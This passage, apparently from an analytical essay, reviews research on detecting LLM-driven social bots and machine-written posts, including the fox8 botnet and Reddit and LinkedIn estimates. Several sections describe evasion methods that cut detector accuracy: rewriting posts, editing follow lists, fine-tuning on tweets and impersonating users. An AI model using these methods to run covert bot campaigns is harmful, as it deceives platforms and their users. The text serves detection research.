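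*Social Bots* reports the makers' own version of the cross-dataset test, which produced many low AUC values. The makers attribute these to a shortage of representative labelled accounts, which they say are prohibitively expensive to label by hand in sufficient numbers when new kinds of bot keep appearing. They see more promise in searching for groups of accounts that act together, each of which may look normal on its own. This fits Cresci and colleagues' results, but the method would miss a person running a single bot.

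By the end of 2022, before ChatGPT had made fluent text available to everyone, the best-known detector already missed many bots that imitated people, and its false positive rate varied widely between groups of users. Its AUC of 0.90 or more measured how well it separated bots from people among the kinds of accounts it was trained on.

### The fox8 botnet

The first well-documented group of bots that apparently used ChatGPT was discovered because its operator carelessly let the bots post ChatGPT's refusals. At the time, ChatGPT refused certain requests with a stock reply that began "as an AI language model". For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer, two of Botometer's makers, searched Twitter for this phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. A manual check of 100 accounts suggested that 76 belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. Several of the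 others linked to the same three dubious news websites. The researchers then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of these sites and named the botnet fox8, after one of them.

The accounts posted mainly about cryptocurrency. They had biographies, used stolen selfies, and posted a mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. Most were more than seven years old. On average they had 74 followers and had posted about 150 tweets, which is normal for a casual user.

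At the usual threshold, Botometer caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer point out that they had trained the tool before ChatGPT existed, and that even an expert would struggle to judge these accounts one at a time. Averaging the output of OpenAI's text classifier over each account's tweets separated fox8 from older human accounts, but it also flagged 41% of a random sample of Twitter users, most of whom were probably people.

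The experiment can't establish that the language model caused Botometer's failure. Botometer relied on profiles, timing and networks as well as text, and the fox8 accounts had old creation dates and a varied mix of activity. Nobody tested the same accounts with copied human text in place of ChatGPT's, and the Rome bots, which used copied text, had mostly evaded an earlier version of Botometer. ChatGPT probably contributed by letting the bots reply to strangers on any subject, which earlier bots could do only clumsily. The failure was also measured at a single threshold, and Yang and Menczer ran Botometer only on the bots, so we don't know whether the bots scored higher or lower than comparable humans.

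As a group, the accounts were much easier to recognise. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation between accounts, whereas real follower counts vary widely. Fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as users in a comparison group who had all posted the same stock phrase. This is encouraging for methods that look for coordination, but they may work less well on other botnets, since an operator who forgot to filter out refusals may also have taken little care to hide the links between accounts.

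### Changing only the posts, or only the contacts

Experiments can isolate the effect of a language model better than observations of real botnets can. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 and ChatGPT, both models from 2023, alter the bots in the TwiBot-20 dataset. In some versions the models rewrote the bots' posts to sound more human, and in others they chose accounts for the bots to follow or unfollow. The researchers then ran existing detectors on the altered accounts.

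The paper reports that these changes reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. That figure matches the fall in the F1 score of BotRGCN, a graph neural network, from 0.766 to 0.539 after a model edited the follow lists. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of bots caught and the share of flagged accounts that are bots, so it is high only if both are. Rewriting posts did less damage. At worst, it reduced the accuracy of BotPercent, a detector that combines several kinds of information, from 75.5% to 64.9%, and it sometimes slightly raised BotRGCN's F1. In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues give BotPercent's accuracy on the unaltered dataset as 84.5%, so the true fall may be larger.

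Hays and colleagues found that the verified badge alone gives 82% accuracy on the same dataset, which makes both starting points look weak. A detector that starts out barely more accurate than the badge has little accuracy to lose. Botometer scored only 53% on the unaltered accounts.

Feng and colleagues also built detectors by fine-tuning ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts and combining its judgments of profiles, posts and contacts by majority vote. The combined detector was 90% accurate on unaltered TwiBot-20 accounts and at least 85% accurate under the various alterations. On TwiBot-22 it was 77% accurate. The bots in both datasets predate ChatGPT, yet the 13-point gap between the datasets is larger than the drop of at most 5 points caused by the alterations. The small drop suggests that the detector relied heavily on features that the language models couldn't change. Feng and colleagues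 didn't alter follower counts or creation dates, because a language model is little help in changing either.

*Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) compares two older detectors on conventional bots and on bots that a language model drove from the start. On the language-model bots, one detector's F1 score fell from 0.757 to 0.708 and the other's from 0.855 to 0.827. These drops of three to five points are surprisingly small, because the detectors relied mainly on profiles and individual tweets, both of which a model can write. But the test used models from 2023 and earlier, and current ones write much more convincingly.

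### Signals that survive better text

If text gets harder to judge, detectors will have to rely on the rest of the account. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tests this approach on 2,432 older, hand-labelled Twitter accounts. A classifier that used only features such as account age, posts per day, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and profile completeness had an AUC of 0.977. Another that used only the biography and one sampled post had an AUC of 0.830. Combining all the features gave 0.981, so text added almost nothing.

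The paper also tests what happens when bots write better. A set of rules removed excess links, hashtags and capital letters from the bots' posts, as a language model might, and the AUC of the text classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785. A second test moved the bots' text features directly towards human values, and the AUC dropped to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history classifier's AUC didn't change because neither test altered its features. No language model wrote any of the posts, so the experiment is a calculation of what would happen if text stopped working as a signal.

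The 0.977 is also less impressive than it looks, for the same reason as the TwiBot-20 scores. Of the humans in the data, 46% had the verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. The geometric mean follower count was roughly 9,800 for humans and about 175 for bots. A classifier can do well on these data by separating famous accounts from obscure ones. The fox8 bots had even fewer followers than the bots in this study, but so do many real people, and a moderator would most need to tell these obscure people apart from bots.

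Account age is also an unreliable signal. Bots in the study were nearly three years younger on average than humans, but most of the fox8 accounts were over seven years old and would have passed as long-standing members. The author acknowledges that operators can buy old accounts or let new ones mature for years. Platforms that require a minimum account age can still make an operation slower or more expensive.

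An account's followers and replies are harder to fake than the list of accounts it follows. An account can choose whom it follows, and BotRGCN performed much worse when Feng and colleagues edited those lists. It can't choose its followers or make real people reply to it. The fox8 bots got around this by following and replying to one another, but that created the dense cluster that revealed them as a group. Network evidence is therefore likely to remain useful longest where a detector has data on both sides of a connection and on many accounts at once.

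### Do simulated bots resemble real ones?

Confirmed LLM-driven accounts are scarce, so researchers also simulate them. In BotSim-24, a dataset from 2024, bots driven by a language model interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combined a language model that reads the profile with features from an account's behaviour and scores from text detectors. Their system was right for 98.5% of accounts in the fox8 dataset and 97.5% in BotSim-24. The researchers then removed parts of the information:

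| Information the classifier used | fox8 accounts (real bots) | BotSim-24 accounts (simulated bots) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, behaviour and posts | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of tweets, replies and retweets only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text-detector scores for posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile was enough on its own in both cases, but the way researchers built the fox8 dataset gives reason to doubt that this would hold for other bots. Yang and Menczer collected the bots in 2023 and took the humans from four datasets that dated from years earlier. In the meantime, Twitter had changed the data it supplied. In 2019, for example, it began to report location sharing as switched off for everyone, according to *Social Bots*, and Wang and colleagues used that setting as a feature. A classifier could score very well by learning which accounts researchers had downloaded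 before the change, which would not help it tell bots from people in data collected on the same day.

The 99% score for profiles in BotSim-24 may reflect how the simulation filled them in. The order of actions was a strong signal for detecting the fox8 bots but almost useless for the simulated ones. This suggests either that the simulation copied human habits well or that fox8 was unusually repetitive. The sequences contain no clock times, so they can't be used to check for the regular posting schedules that have often revealed automation.

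Other detectors also ranked very differently on the two datasets. One version of BotRGCN was right for 97% of the fox8 accounts and 66% of the simulated ones, while BotDGT, which tracks how a network changes over time, was right for 56% and 84%. If the simulation reproduced what matters about real LLM-driven bots, a detector that did well on one dataset should usually do well on the other. CACL was right for at least 97% of accounts in both, but Wang and colleagues trained and tested their own system within each dataset, so their results don't show whether a detector that learned from simulated bots would find real ones.

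Trokhymovych and colleagues' text classifier did much worse on Twitter bots that had revealed themselves than on the machine imitations it was trained on. The change of platform probably explains part of the drop. Until someone runs a similar test on whole accounts, a high score on simulated bots is best read as evidence that the detector can learn that simulation.

### How much accuracy did language models take away?

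The studies so far measured different things, so the figures in the table can't be compared precisely across rows. They can still be used to roughly compare the drops in accuracy that involve language models with those that don't.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Before | After | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci and colleagues | Amazon bots, then Rome bots | BotOrNot's catch rate | 95% | 21% | No |
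| Hays and colleagues | Familiar datasets, then TwiBot-20 | Accuracy of a random forest | 80% | 52% | No |
| *Are you in a Masquerade?* | Conventional bots, then LLM-driven bots | F1 of two detectors | 0.76 and 0.85 | 0.71 and 0.83 | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Rewritten posts | BotPercent's accuracy, worst case | 75.5% | 64.9% | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Edited follow lists | BotRGCN's F1, worst case | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |
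| *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* | Posts tidied by rules | AUC of a text classifier | 0.84 | 0.79 | Imitated |
| Yang and Menczer | fox8 bots | Botometer's catch rate | Not measured | About 0% | Yes |

Detectors' scores fell more when they faced an unfamiliar group of bots than when they faced rewritten posts. BotOrNot's score fell 74 points between two groups of spammers, neither of which used a language model, a larger drop than any before-and-after drop in the table. Better text alone lowered scores by three to eleven points in these experiments. The accounts were otherwise the same or similar, so that drop is due to the text, and it has probably grown with newer models. But even if text became worthless as a signal, a detector would lose accuracy only to the extent that it had relied on text, and the best account-level detectors relied on it rather little.

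ChatGPT may have caused the near-zero catch rate on fox8, or it may be the old failure to recognise unfamiliar bots. The two are hard to separate without a figure from before ChatGPT. I lean towards the second explanation for most of it, because Botometer had failed in the same way on human-looking bots in 2017.

### Accounts that outsiders can no longer see

Settling that would require new data, and researchers have had little since 2023. Every version of Botometer depended on Twitter's API, which let outside software download profiles, posts and follow lists. The company, now called X, ended free access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought it, and many research projects stopped. The makers of Botometer describe this in *Social Bots*, written at the end of 2023. Facebook had never offered comparable data on individual accounts, which is one reason almost all the evidence in this field concerns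 Twitter.

Access had been fragile even before that. Detectors depend on the data that the platform supplies, and a change to location settings in 2019 removed a useful signal from Botometer overnight. Limits on download speed also pushed researchers towards profile data, which they could collect quickly, and away from follow lists, which now look like some of the more durable evidence.

Researchers lost access to Twitter data a few months after ChatGPT's release, just as the bots were changing. Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their analysis or to find new botnets of the same kind. Feng and colleagues wanted to test their detectors on more recent bots but could not, because X had cancelled its programme for academic researchers. Instead, they used language models to alter accounts from 2022 and earlier.

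Both detection studies from 2026 had to compromise on data. Wang and colleagues relied on the fox8 accounts from 2023 and on simulated bots. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* uses accounts old enough that the author measured their ages from January 2018. The author also wanted to test the classifier on TwiBot-20, but applying for the labels took too long, so that check covered 100 unlabeled accounts. Neither study can show how often its detector would be right about an account on X today.

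The EU's Digital Services Act may reopen some of this data by requiring large platforms to give researchers access, though Botometer's makers doubted at the time whether researchers would get what they needed. A useful sample for bot detection would include ordinary, little-known users from the same month as the bots. The benchmarks went wrong largely because they compared bots with people who were famous, who had tweeted about earthquakes or whose accounts researchers had downloaded years earlier. X could assemble a better sample from its own records. Without one, outsiders can't measure a detector's catch rate and false positive rate on current accounts, and any estimate of how many bots are on the platform depends on both.

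## Can software recognise machine-written posts from the text alone?

When Feng and colleagues had language models rewrite bots' posts, account-level detectors lost little accuracy because they also use profiles and contacts, whereas text detectors use only the words. Text detectors matter more now that X has closed most of its account data to outsiders, and many published estimates of how much machines write on social platforms depend on them.

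### How detectors score a text

Statistical detectors need no examples of machine writing. They use the fact that a language model, before each word, gives a probability to every word that could come next. Chat assistants mostly write words that other language models also rate as likely, while people more often choose something further down the list. Fast-DetectGPT measures this tendency with a formula that Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) give in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. In simplified notation it is

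*d* = Σ(*ℓ* − *E*) / √(Σ*V*)

For each position in the text, *ℓ* is the log-probability of the word the writer chose, *E* is the average log-probability of words drawn from the scoring model at that position, and *V* is the variance of the drawn words' log-probability. A positive score means that the writer's words were, on average, more likely than words drawn from the scoring model.

Suppose the scoring model gives three possible words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at every position. A cautious writer picks them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and an adventurous writer 60%, 25% and 15%. Over 100 words, the cautious writer's score averages about +2.3 and the adventurous writer's −2.3. Chance moves any score by about 1, so the two writers are easy to tell apart. Over 16 words, the averages are +0.9 and −0.9, and the scores overlap a good deal.

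Unusual subjects would mislead a detector that measured only how surprising the words are. A model asked for a story about a beekeeper on Mars has to use improbable words, which normally point to a human. Fast-DetectGPT allows for this by subtracting *E*. Binoculars uses two similar language models. It measures how surprising the text is to the first model and divides that by how surprising the second model's predictions at the same positions are to the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays comparable across subjects, and a low ratio points to a machine.

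Both methods still need a threshold, and one that suits news articles may not suit tweets. Fast-DetectGPT also works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text. Outsiders can't get the necessary probabilities from a closed model such as GPT-4o, so they must use an open model instead, which may assign different probabilities to the same words.

Researchers usually build a trained classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model, such as RoBERTa (2019), on thousands of posts labelled human or machine. The classifier can learn any regular difference between the two groups, from emojis to sentence rhythm, including differences that come only from how the researchers collected the posts. It does very well on text like its training data, but how well it works on other text is always an open question.

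### Posts from a model fine-tuned on tweets

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested both kinds of detector on short posts in the style of X. They took 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022, 1,000 on each of 11 contentious topics such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models) wrote 505,159 posts on the same topics. Some were rewrites or variations of a human tweet. Others were written from only a description of a topic and a stance, which the researchers consider closer to how a real influence campaign would work. They also fine-tuned each model on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019 and had it write from the same descriptions.

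The table shows how accurately several judges distinguished human tweets from an equal number of posts that GPT-4o wrote from a topic description. The human judges worked with a smaller sample.

| Judge | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o fine-tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier trained on that same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars with its standard threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
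| Human judges | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The human judges were 250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They did only a little better than guessing with ordinary GPT-4o (3,640 judgments) and barely better with the fine-tuned model (3,360 judgments). GPTZero was far better than the judges at recognising ordinary GPT-4o but slightly worse at recognising the fine-tuned model.

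Simple features distinguished ordinary GPT-4o's posts from human tweets. In a random pair of one machine post and one human tweet, the machine post nearly always contained more emojis. It was also usually longer, and less likely to mention another user or include a link. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences but overcorrected hashtag use. Ordinary GPT-4o used more hashtags than people did and the fine-tuned version used fewer, which left some evidence for a classifier to use.

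GPTZero's errors were almost all machine posts that it labelled human. In a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the share of machine posts caught and the share of human posts left unflagged. GPTZero scored 97.1% in the test with ordinary GPT-4o-mini, so it can't have flagged more than about 6% of the human tweets. If it flagged human tweets at the same rate in the test with fine-tuned GPT-4o, its accuracy of 49.4% means that it caught at most about 5% of the machine posts.

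By the total variation (TV) bound, even 71.6% accuracy means that the fine-tuned posts differed from human tweets by a TV of at least 0.43. The words held a good deal of evidence, but using it required training examples from the fine-tuned model, which a real operator would keep private.

Dawkins and colleagues therefore tried substitutes for the model that had written the posts. Classifiers trained on the ordinary models' posts were right only 50% to 56% of the time on the fine-tuned models' posts. Classifiers trained on a different fine-tuned model did better, at 60% to 78%. Substitutes worked less well for statistical detectors. On the fine-tuned Llama models, Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.82 when its scoring model was the exact one that had written the posts, but generally scored well below that when it used a closely related model. For fine-tuned GPT-4o, no scoring model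 they tried gave an AUC above 0.56.

From this they conclude that detection isn't feasible if the operator's model stays private. That seems too strong for the trained classifiers. A classifier trained on posts from a fine-tuned Llama model was right 67% of the time on the hardest case, the GPT-4o version fine-tuned on the most tweets. One trained on that version's own posts was right 72% of the time. Under the normal model used earlier for averaging posts, ten independent posts judged at 67% would give an AUC of about 0.97 for an account. A real defender would do worse, since all of these models were trained on the same set of tweets and answered the same kind of prompt. But collecting more posts can improve a detector that is right 67% of the time, though not one that is right 49% of the time.

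These models are from 2024, and commercial detectors change often, so GPTZero's scores go out of date quickly. Pangram, the company behind Spero's data, puts the false positive rate of its Pangram 3 model at 0.01%, according to IT之家's *社交媒体超四分之一长文为AI生成，LinkedIn成重灾区* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company also acknowledges that the model may be better at recognising human writing than machine writing. That is a sensible priority for software that can get people accused, but the false positive rate doesn't measure how many machine posts the model misses. The main figures from Pangram's social media study cover posts of more than 250 words, and Spero himself calls social media one of the hardest places to study, much harder than news articles or Amazon reviews. Dawkins and colleagues' test is still more relevant to posts of one or two sentences, and GPTZero did well in it on ordinary model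 output.

### Imitations of real users

Trokhymovych and colleagues made the task harder in another way, by having models impersonate 6,326 particular people from 36 Reddit communities and Telegram chats, in 17 languages. A language model first wrote a persona for each person from their past messages. Either an 8-billion-parameter Gemma model or a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote a reply that the person might have posted in a given thread. Both models are much newer than those in Dawkins and colleagues' test. In half the conditions, the model writing the reply also received the person's replies in similar threads.

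The three detectors that need no training had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.68 on these imitations, far below the 0.97 of the researchers' own RoBERTa classifier. On single tweets from the fox8 botnet, though, that classifier's AUC was only 0.71, and none of their others exceeded 0.72. Both research teams found much the same pattern, with trained classifiers excellent on posts from the models they learned from and mediocre on posts from others.

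Classifiers from other teams show this even more clearly. OSM-Det, trained on AI text in the style of social media, had an AUC of 0.999 on its own kind of data, 0.60 on the imitations and 0.62 on fox8. A classifier trained on MultiSocial, a collection of AI paraphrases of social media posts, fell from 0.97 on its own kind of data to 0.70 on the imitations and 0.58 on fox8. Outside their own kind of data, both were about as weak as detectors with no training. A high score on a detector's own dataset is therefore almost useless for predicting how well it will work on a live platform.

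Detectors' scores also varied with the model, the information it received and the language:

- **Model size.** Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.74 on text from the smaller Gemma model and 0.63 on text from the larger Qwen model. The RoBERTa classifier's fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.
- **Past replies.** Access to the person's earlier replies lowered the RoBERTa classifier's AUC from 0.99 to 0.95, and that of the MultiSocial classifier from 0.75 to 0.66.
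- **Language.** The RoBERTa classifier had an AUC of at least 0.93 in every language except Chinese, where it had 0.73. Fast-DetectGPT was also at its weakest in Chinese, at 0.57.

Neither imitation method involved fine-tuning. Trokhymovych and colleagues argue that operators are less likely to use fine-tuning at scale because it takes substantially more resources. That is hard to accept, at least for learning a platform's general style, because Dawkins and colleagues paid between 3 cents and 26 dollars per model. Fine-tuning a separate model for every imitated person would cost more. Neither team observed what real operators do, so the 0.97 probably describes a careless operator better than a careful one.

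A platform usually wants to know about accounts rather than posts, so the researchers also averaged each detector's scores over all of an account's messages. On fox8 this helped every detector they tried:

| Detector | AUC for one fox8 message | AUC for a whole fox8 account |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Classifier using hand-picked linguistic features | 0.60 | 0.91 |
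| Trained classifier based on Gemma | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Trained classifier based on RoBERTa | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Trained classifier based on mBERT | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The bottom three were nearly identical on single messages but clearly different on accounts. Under the normal model, averaging helped the mBERT version as much as about 15 independent messages would, and the Gemma version only as much as about 7. The Gemma version probably made more of its mistakes repeatedly on the same people, and averaging can't remove those.

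Averaging amplifies any consistent difference between two groups, whatever its cause. In the fox8 dataset, the bots' posts also differ from the humans' posts in date and probably in subject, so some of the gain may not come from machine writing. The classifiers trained on Reddit and Telegram couldn't have learned fox8's quirks directly, which makes their results more believable than those of detectors trained and tested on the same collection. Even so, Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their detector for automatic bans, because it can mistake real people for bots.

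### Human posts that detectors flag

An AUC doesn't measure how many people a detector will wrongly flag at a particular threshold. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* by running detectors on comments from 2019, when hardly anyone could have posted convincing machine text, so almost every flag is a false positive. They used political discussions on Reddit and YouTube and kept only comments of more than 50 tokens, because the detectors were even less reliable on shorter ones.

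Besides Binoculars, they tested three other detectors. RADAR is a classifier trained against a model that paraphrases text to evade detection. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite the text and counts the changes, since models tend to change machine-written text less. Ghostbuster is a simple classifier trained on word probabilities from several weaker language models. The table shows the percentage of comments each detector flagged in three Reddit communities in 2019 and 2024.

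| Detector | r/Democrats, 2019 → 2024 | r/Republican, 2019 → 2024 | r/BlackPeopleTwitter, 2019 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5 → 72.2 | 40.0 → 40.1 | 72.9 → 70.1 |
| Binoculars | 15.2 → 15.1 | 14.6 → 10.0 | 21.4 → 20.5 |
| RAIDAR | 17.9 → 23.3 | 11.2 → 22.2 | 8.7 → 10.2 |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3 → 15.3 | 18.1 → 17.9 | 12.5 → 16.8 |

Dutta and colleagues set RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to a false positive rate of 1% on the kind of text their developers had used. On Reddit comments, the rate was 9 to 18 times as high. A 1% rate from a vendor or a research paper therefore means little until someone measures it again in the setting where the detector will run. Suppose 4.4% of a community's comments are machine-written, the share Spero's software found across Reddit. If Binoculars caught every one of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the others, only 23% of its flags would be right.

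According to the audit, detectors also flag liberal discussion more often than conservative discussion, and Black and LGBTQ+ communities more often than others. The evidence for the political difference comes mostly from RADAR, which flagged 62% in the liberal community and 40% in the conservative one. Binoculars flagged almost the same share in both communities, and Ghostbuster flagged more in r/Republican. On YouTube, the differences between comments on Fox News and MSNBC were mostly within the margins of error.

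The evidence on minority communities is also mixed. RADAR and Binoculars flagged r/BlackPeopleTwitter most often of the three communities, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged it least. The evidence is stronger for comments on LGBTQ+ subjects. Ghostbuster wrongly flagged 27% to 30% of such YouTube comments from 2019, compared with 17% to 21% of political comments on the same news channels, and RAIDAR's rates were also higher for the LGBTQ+ comments. It isn't clear what in the comments caused this, but a person's risk of being wrongly flagged depends on what they write about and which detector the moderators use.

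The best-known bias in detectors is against non-native English writers, which Ibrahim and Zaki report from 2023 work by Liang and colleagues. This may be because the scoring formula in statistical detectors treats common word choices as a sign of a machine, and people with smaller English vocabularies tend to choose common words. Dutta and colleagues' audit can't show how large this effect is in online discussion, because Reddit and YouTube comments don't identify the writer's first language.

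Retraining a detector on its mistakes helps somewhat. Dutta and colleagues added old human comments that RAIDAR had wrongly flagged to its training data, labelled as human, and repeated the process. RAIDAR's false positive rate on YouTube fell from 14.8% to 9.3% for Fox News comments and from 16.9% to 15.3% for MSNBC comments. Both rates are still far above the 1% they were aiming for.

### Estimates of machine text on Reddit

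False positives also badly distort estimates of how much text is machine-written, as in Dutta and colleagues' figures for r/Republican. If we treat each detector's 2019 rate as its false positive rate, the change by 2024 should reflect machine text. RAIDAR's flags rose by 11 percentage points, Ghostbuster's and RADAR's hardly moved, and Binoculars' fell by nearly 5 points, which would imply a negative amount of machine text. Sampling error of about 3 or 4 points on each figure explains only some of the spread.

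La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd*, tried to avoid false positives with strict rules. They collected 38 million comments from 51 large Reddit communities between January 2022 and December 2024, but scored only those of 250 tokens or more, which left 9 million. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gave an estimated probability of at least 0.99.

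| Type of community | Share of scored comments | Share of flagged comments | Highest monthly share in one community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.3% in r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3% in r/politics, September 2023 |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.5% in r/teenagers, February 2023 |
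| Chit-chat | 9% | 5% | 3.1% in r/funny, May 2023 |

La Cava and colleagues describe machine text as more common in communities for technical knowledge and social support. Their counts support this for information seeking. But social-support communities supplied half of the scored comments and only 27% of the flagged ones, so comments there were, on average, only a little over a third as likely to be flagged as comments elsewhere in the sample. r/malefashionadvice was an exception, with a peak in flagged text, while r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth had very little.

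The high share in the identity communities comes largely from r/teenagers, where the detector was already flagging comments before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues looked at some of these comments, found them repetitive and lacking punctuation, and suspect they came from early text-generation tools. False positives seem at least as likely to me, because repetitive text is easy to predict and a statistical detector scores predictable text as machine-written. The same weakness could have inflated the peak of 8.5%.

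In most other communities, the first measurable rise came in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. That is good evidence that the strict threshold kept false positives low there, but it also missed machine text. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimate, and the extra comments could be missed machine text or wrongly flagged human text. Counting how many pre-ChatGPT comments cross the lower threshold would help to tell which.

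Models also keep improving while the detector stays the same. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Fast-DetectGPT on comments of at least 200 characters by four models. The AUC was 0.79 for GPT-4o, but between 0.55 and 0.66 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. La Cava and colleagues found that machine text surged in the months after ChatGPT's release and then settled at a lower level. The comments they studied are longer and so easier to judge, but part of the later drop may be due to people moving to models that the detector recognises less well.

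An earlier study estimated that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2024 were machine-written. It used OSM-Det, the detector that had an AUC of 0.58 on Trokhymovych and colleagues' Reddit messages. The posts in the earlier study may have been easier to judge than these imitations, but with a detector this close to guessing, the 2.5% estimate could be several times too high or too low.

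Ibrahim and Zaki avoided labelling any text. They wanted to know whether AI-written posts had hidden a fall in the number of people asking for help on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. They compared informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with hobby communities such as r/knitting. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the Fast-DetectGPT scores of each community's posts from January 2021 to November 2022, and again from January 2024 to November 2025.
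2. Take the change in the informational communities and subtract the change in the hobby communities. A detector that always scores some group of writers too high adds the same error in both periods, so the error cancels.
3. Have four language models write posts to match 300 real ones, and measure how much higher they score than human posts. The gap ranged from 1.56 points for GLM-5.2 to 2.48 for GPT-4o.
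4. Divide the result of the second step by that gap to get the extra share of machine-written posts.

The second step gave 0.053 points, so the extra share of machine posts is 0.053 / 2.48, or 2.1%, if they resemble GPT-4o's, and 3.4% if they resemble GLM-5.2's. That share would have had to be about 5.1% to hide the smallest decline that earlier research had reported on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude from these estimates and from counts of posts that people did not stop asking one another for help. The detector evidence alone is weaker, because the margin of error extends above 5.1% for three of the four models.

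I would not rely heavily on the 2% to 3% figure either. Average scores fell in both kinds of community between the two periods, which at face value would mean that Reddit had less machine text in 2025 than before ChatGPT. The extra share appears only because scores fell more for hobby posts than for informational posts. Growth in machine text could cause that, but so could a change in what hobbyists write about or in who is posting. Adjusting for post length did not change the result.

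Comments in informational communities showed no extra rise. Binoculars, the better of the two detectors on comments, estimated the change at −0.5%, with a margin of error from −3.0% to +2.2%. It could recognise comments by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but was much weaker on DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.70. The result rules out a large extra rise in answers from the first two models but is far less conclusive for the other two.

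This doesn't contradict La Cava and colleagues, who found many flagged comments in information-seeking communities. The peak they found in r/askscience came in July 2023, and Ibrahim and Zaki left out all of 2023. Ibrahim and Zaki also put r/askscience and r/explainlikeimfive in a separate group for idle curiosity, where they estimated an extra machine share of 5% to 8% for posts and, with Fast-DetectGPT, about 6% for comments. Those figures are very uncertain because the group has only six communities, but they are consistent with La Cava and colleagues' finding.

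### Three figures for LinkedIn

Where machine text is common, a detector's misses matter more than its false positives. For LinkedIn, three companies have published figures for the middle of 2026:

| Company | Share called AI | Which posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 41% | Posts of more than 250 words, scanned by users of its browser extension, April to June |
| GPTZero | 42% | Posts scanned by users of its browser extension, July |
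| Originality.ai | 81% | 5,000 public posts of at least 100 words on nine topics, July |

Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reported that GPTZero's figure was about 30% in March. The Originality.ai figure comes from AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026).

A gap of 40 points can't come from chance. If the true share were 42% in Originality.ai's sample too, its detector would have had to flag about two thirds of all human posts, even if it caught every machine post. If the true share were 81% in GPTZero's sample, GPTZero would have caught only about half of the machine posts. The samples differ in that posts in an extension user's feed come from people the user follows or LinkedIn recommends, while Originality.ai chose nine topics, which may attract more promotional writing. Posts that a person drafted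 and a model polished are probably common on a site with a button for AI help, and the companies may also classify them differently.

Dawkins and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how far the true share of machine-written LinkedIn posts could be from the 42% that GPTZero flagged. If GPTZero flagged 6% of human posts and caught every machine post, the true share would be about 38%. If it flagged no human posts and caught 60% of machine posts, about the best it can have done on human tweets rewritten by GPT-4o, the true share would be 70%. It probably catches a larger share of machine posts on LinkedIn, because posts there are longer than tweets. Still, correcting for the errors mostly raises the estimate, so a true share somewhat above 42% is more likely than one below it.

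Pangram's figure, 41%, is similar. If its false positive rate is near the 0.01% that the company reports, almost none of those posts would be human, and any machine posts it missed would raise the total. Comparisons between platforms within one company's data are more reliable than the percentages themselves. According to *LinkedIn found in the deep end of the AI slop pool* (Pash, 2026), LinkedIn supplied two thirds of the posts that Pangram flagged but only about a third of those it scanned. Detector error alone could explain that difference only if it were much larger on LinkedIn than on other platforms. It could well be somewhat larger, since corporate prose is predictable, but probably not by that much.

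### Small campaigns on X

Estimates for a whole platform can hide a small group of accounts that pushes one message for a few days. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, tested ways to find such groups by mixing posts written by a GPT model into real streams of messages. Of the several detectors compared, a RoBERTa classifier did best, and adding up its scores by user, time window and topic recovered the planted campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, the method found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

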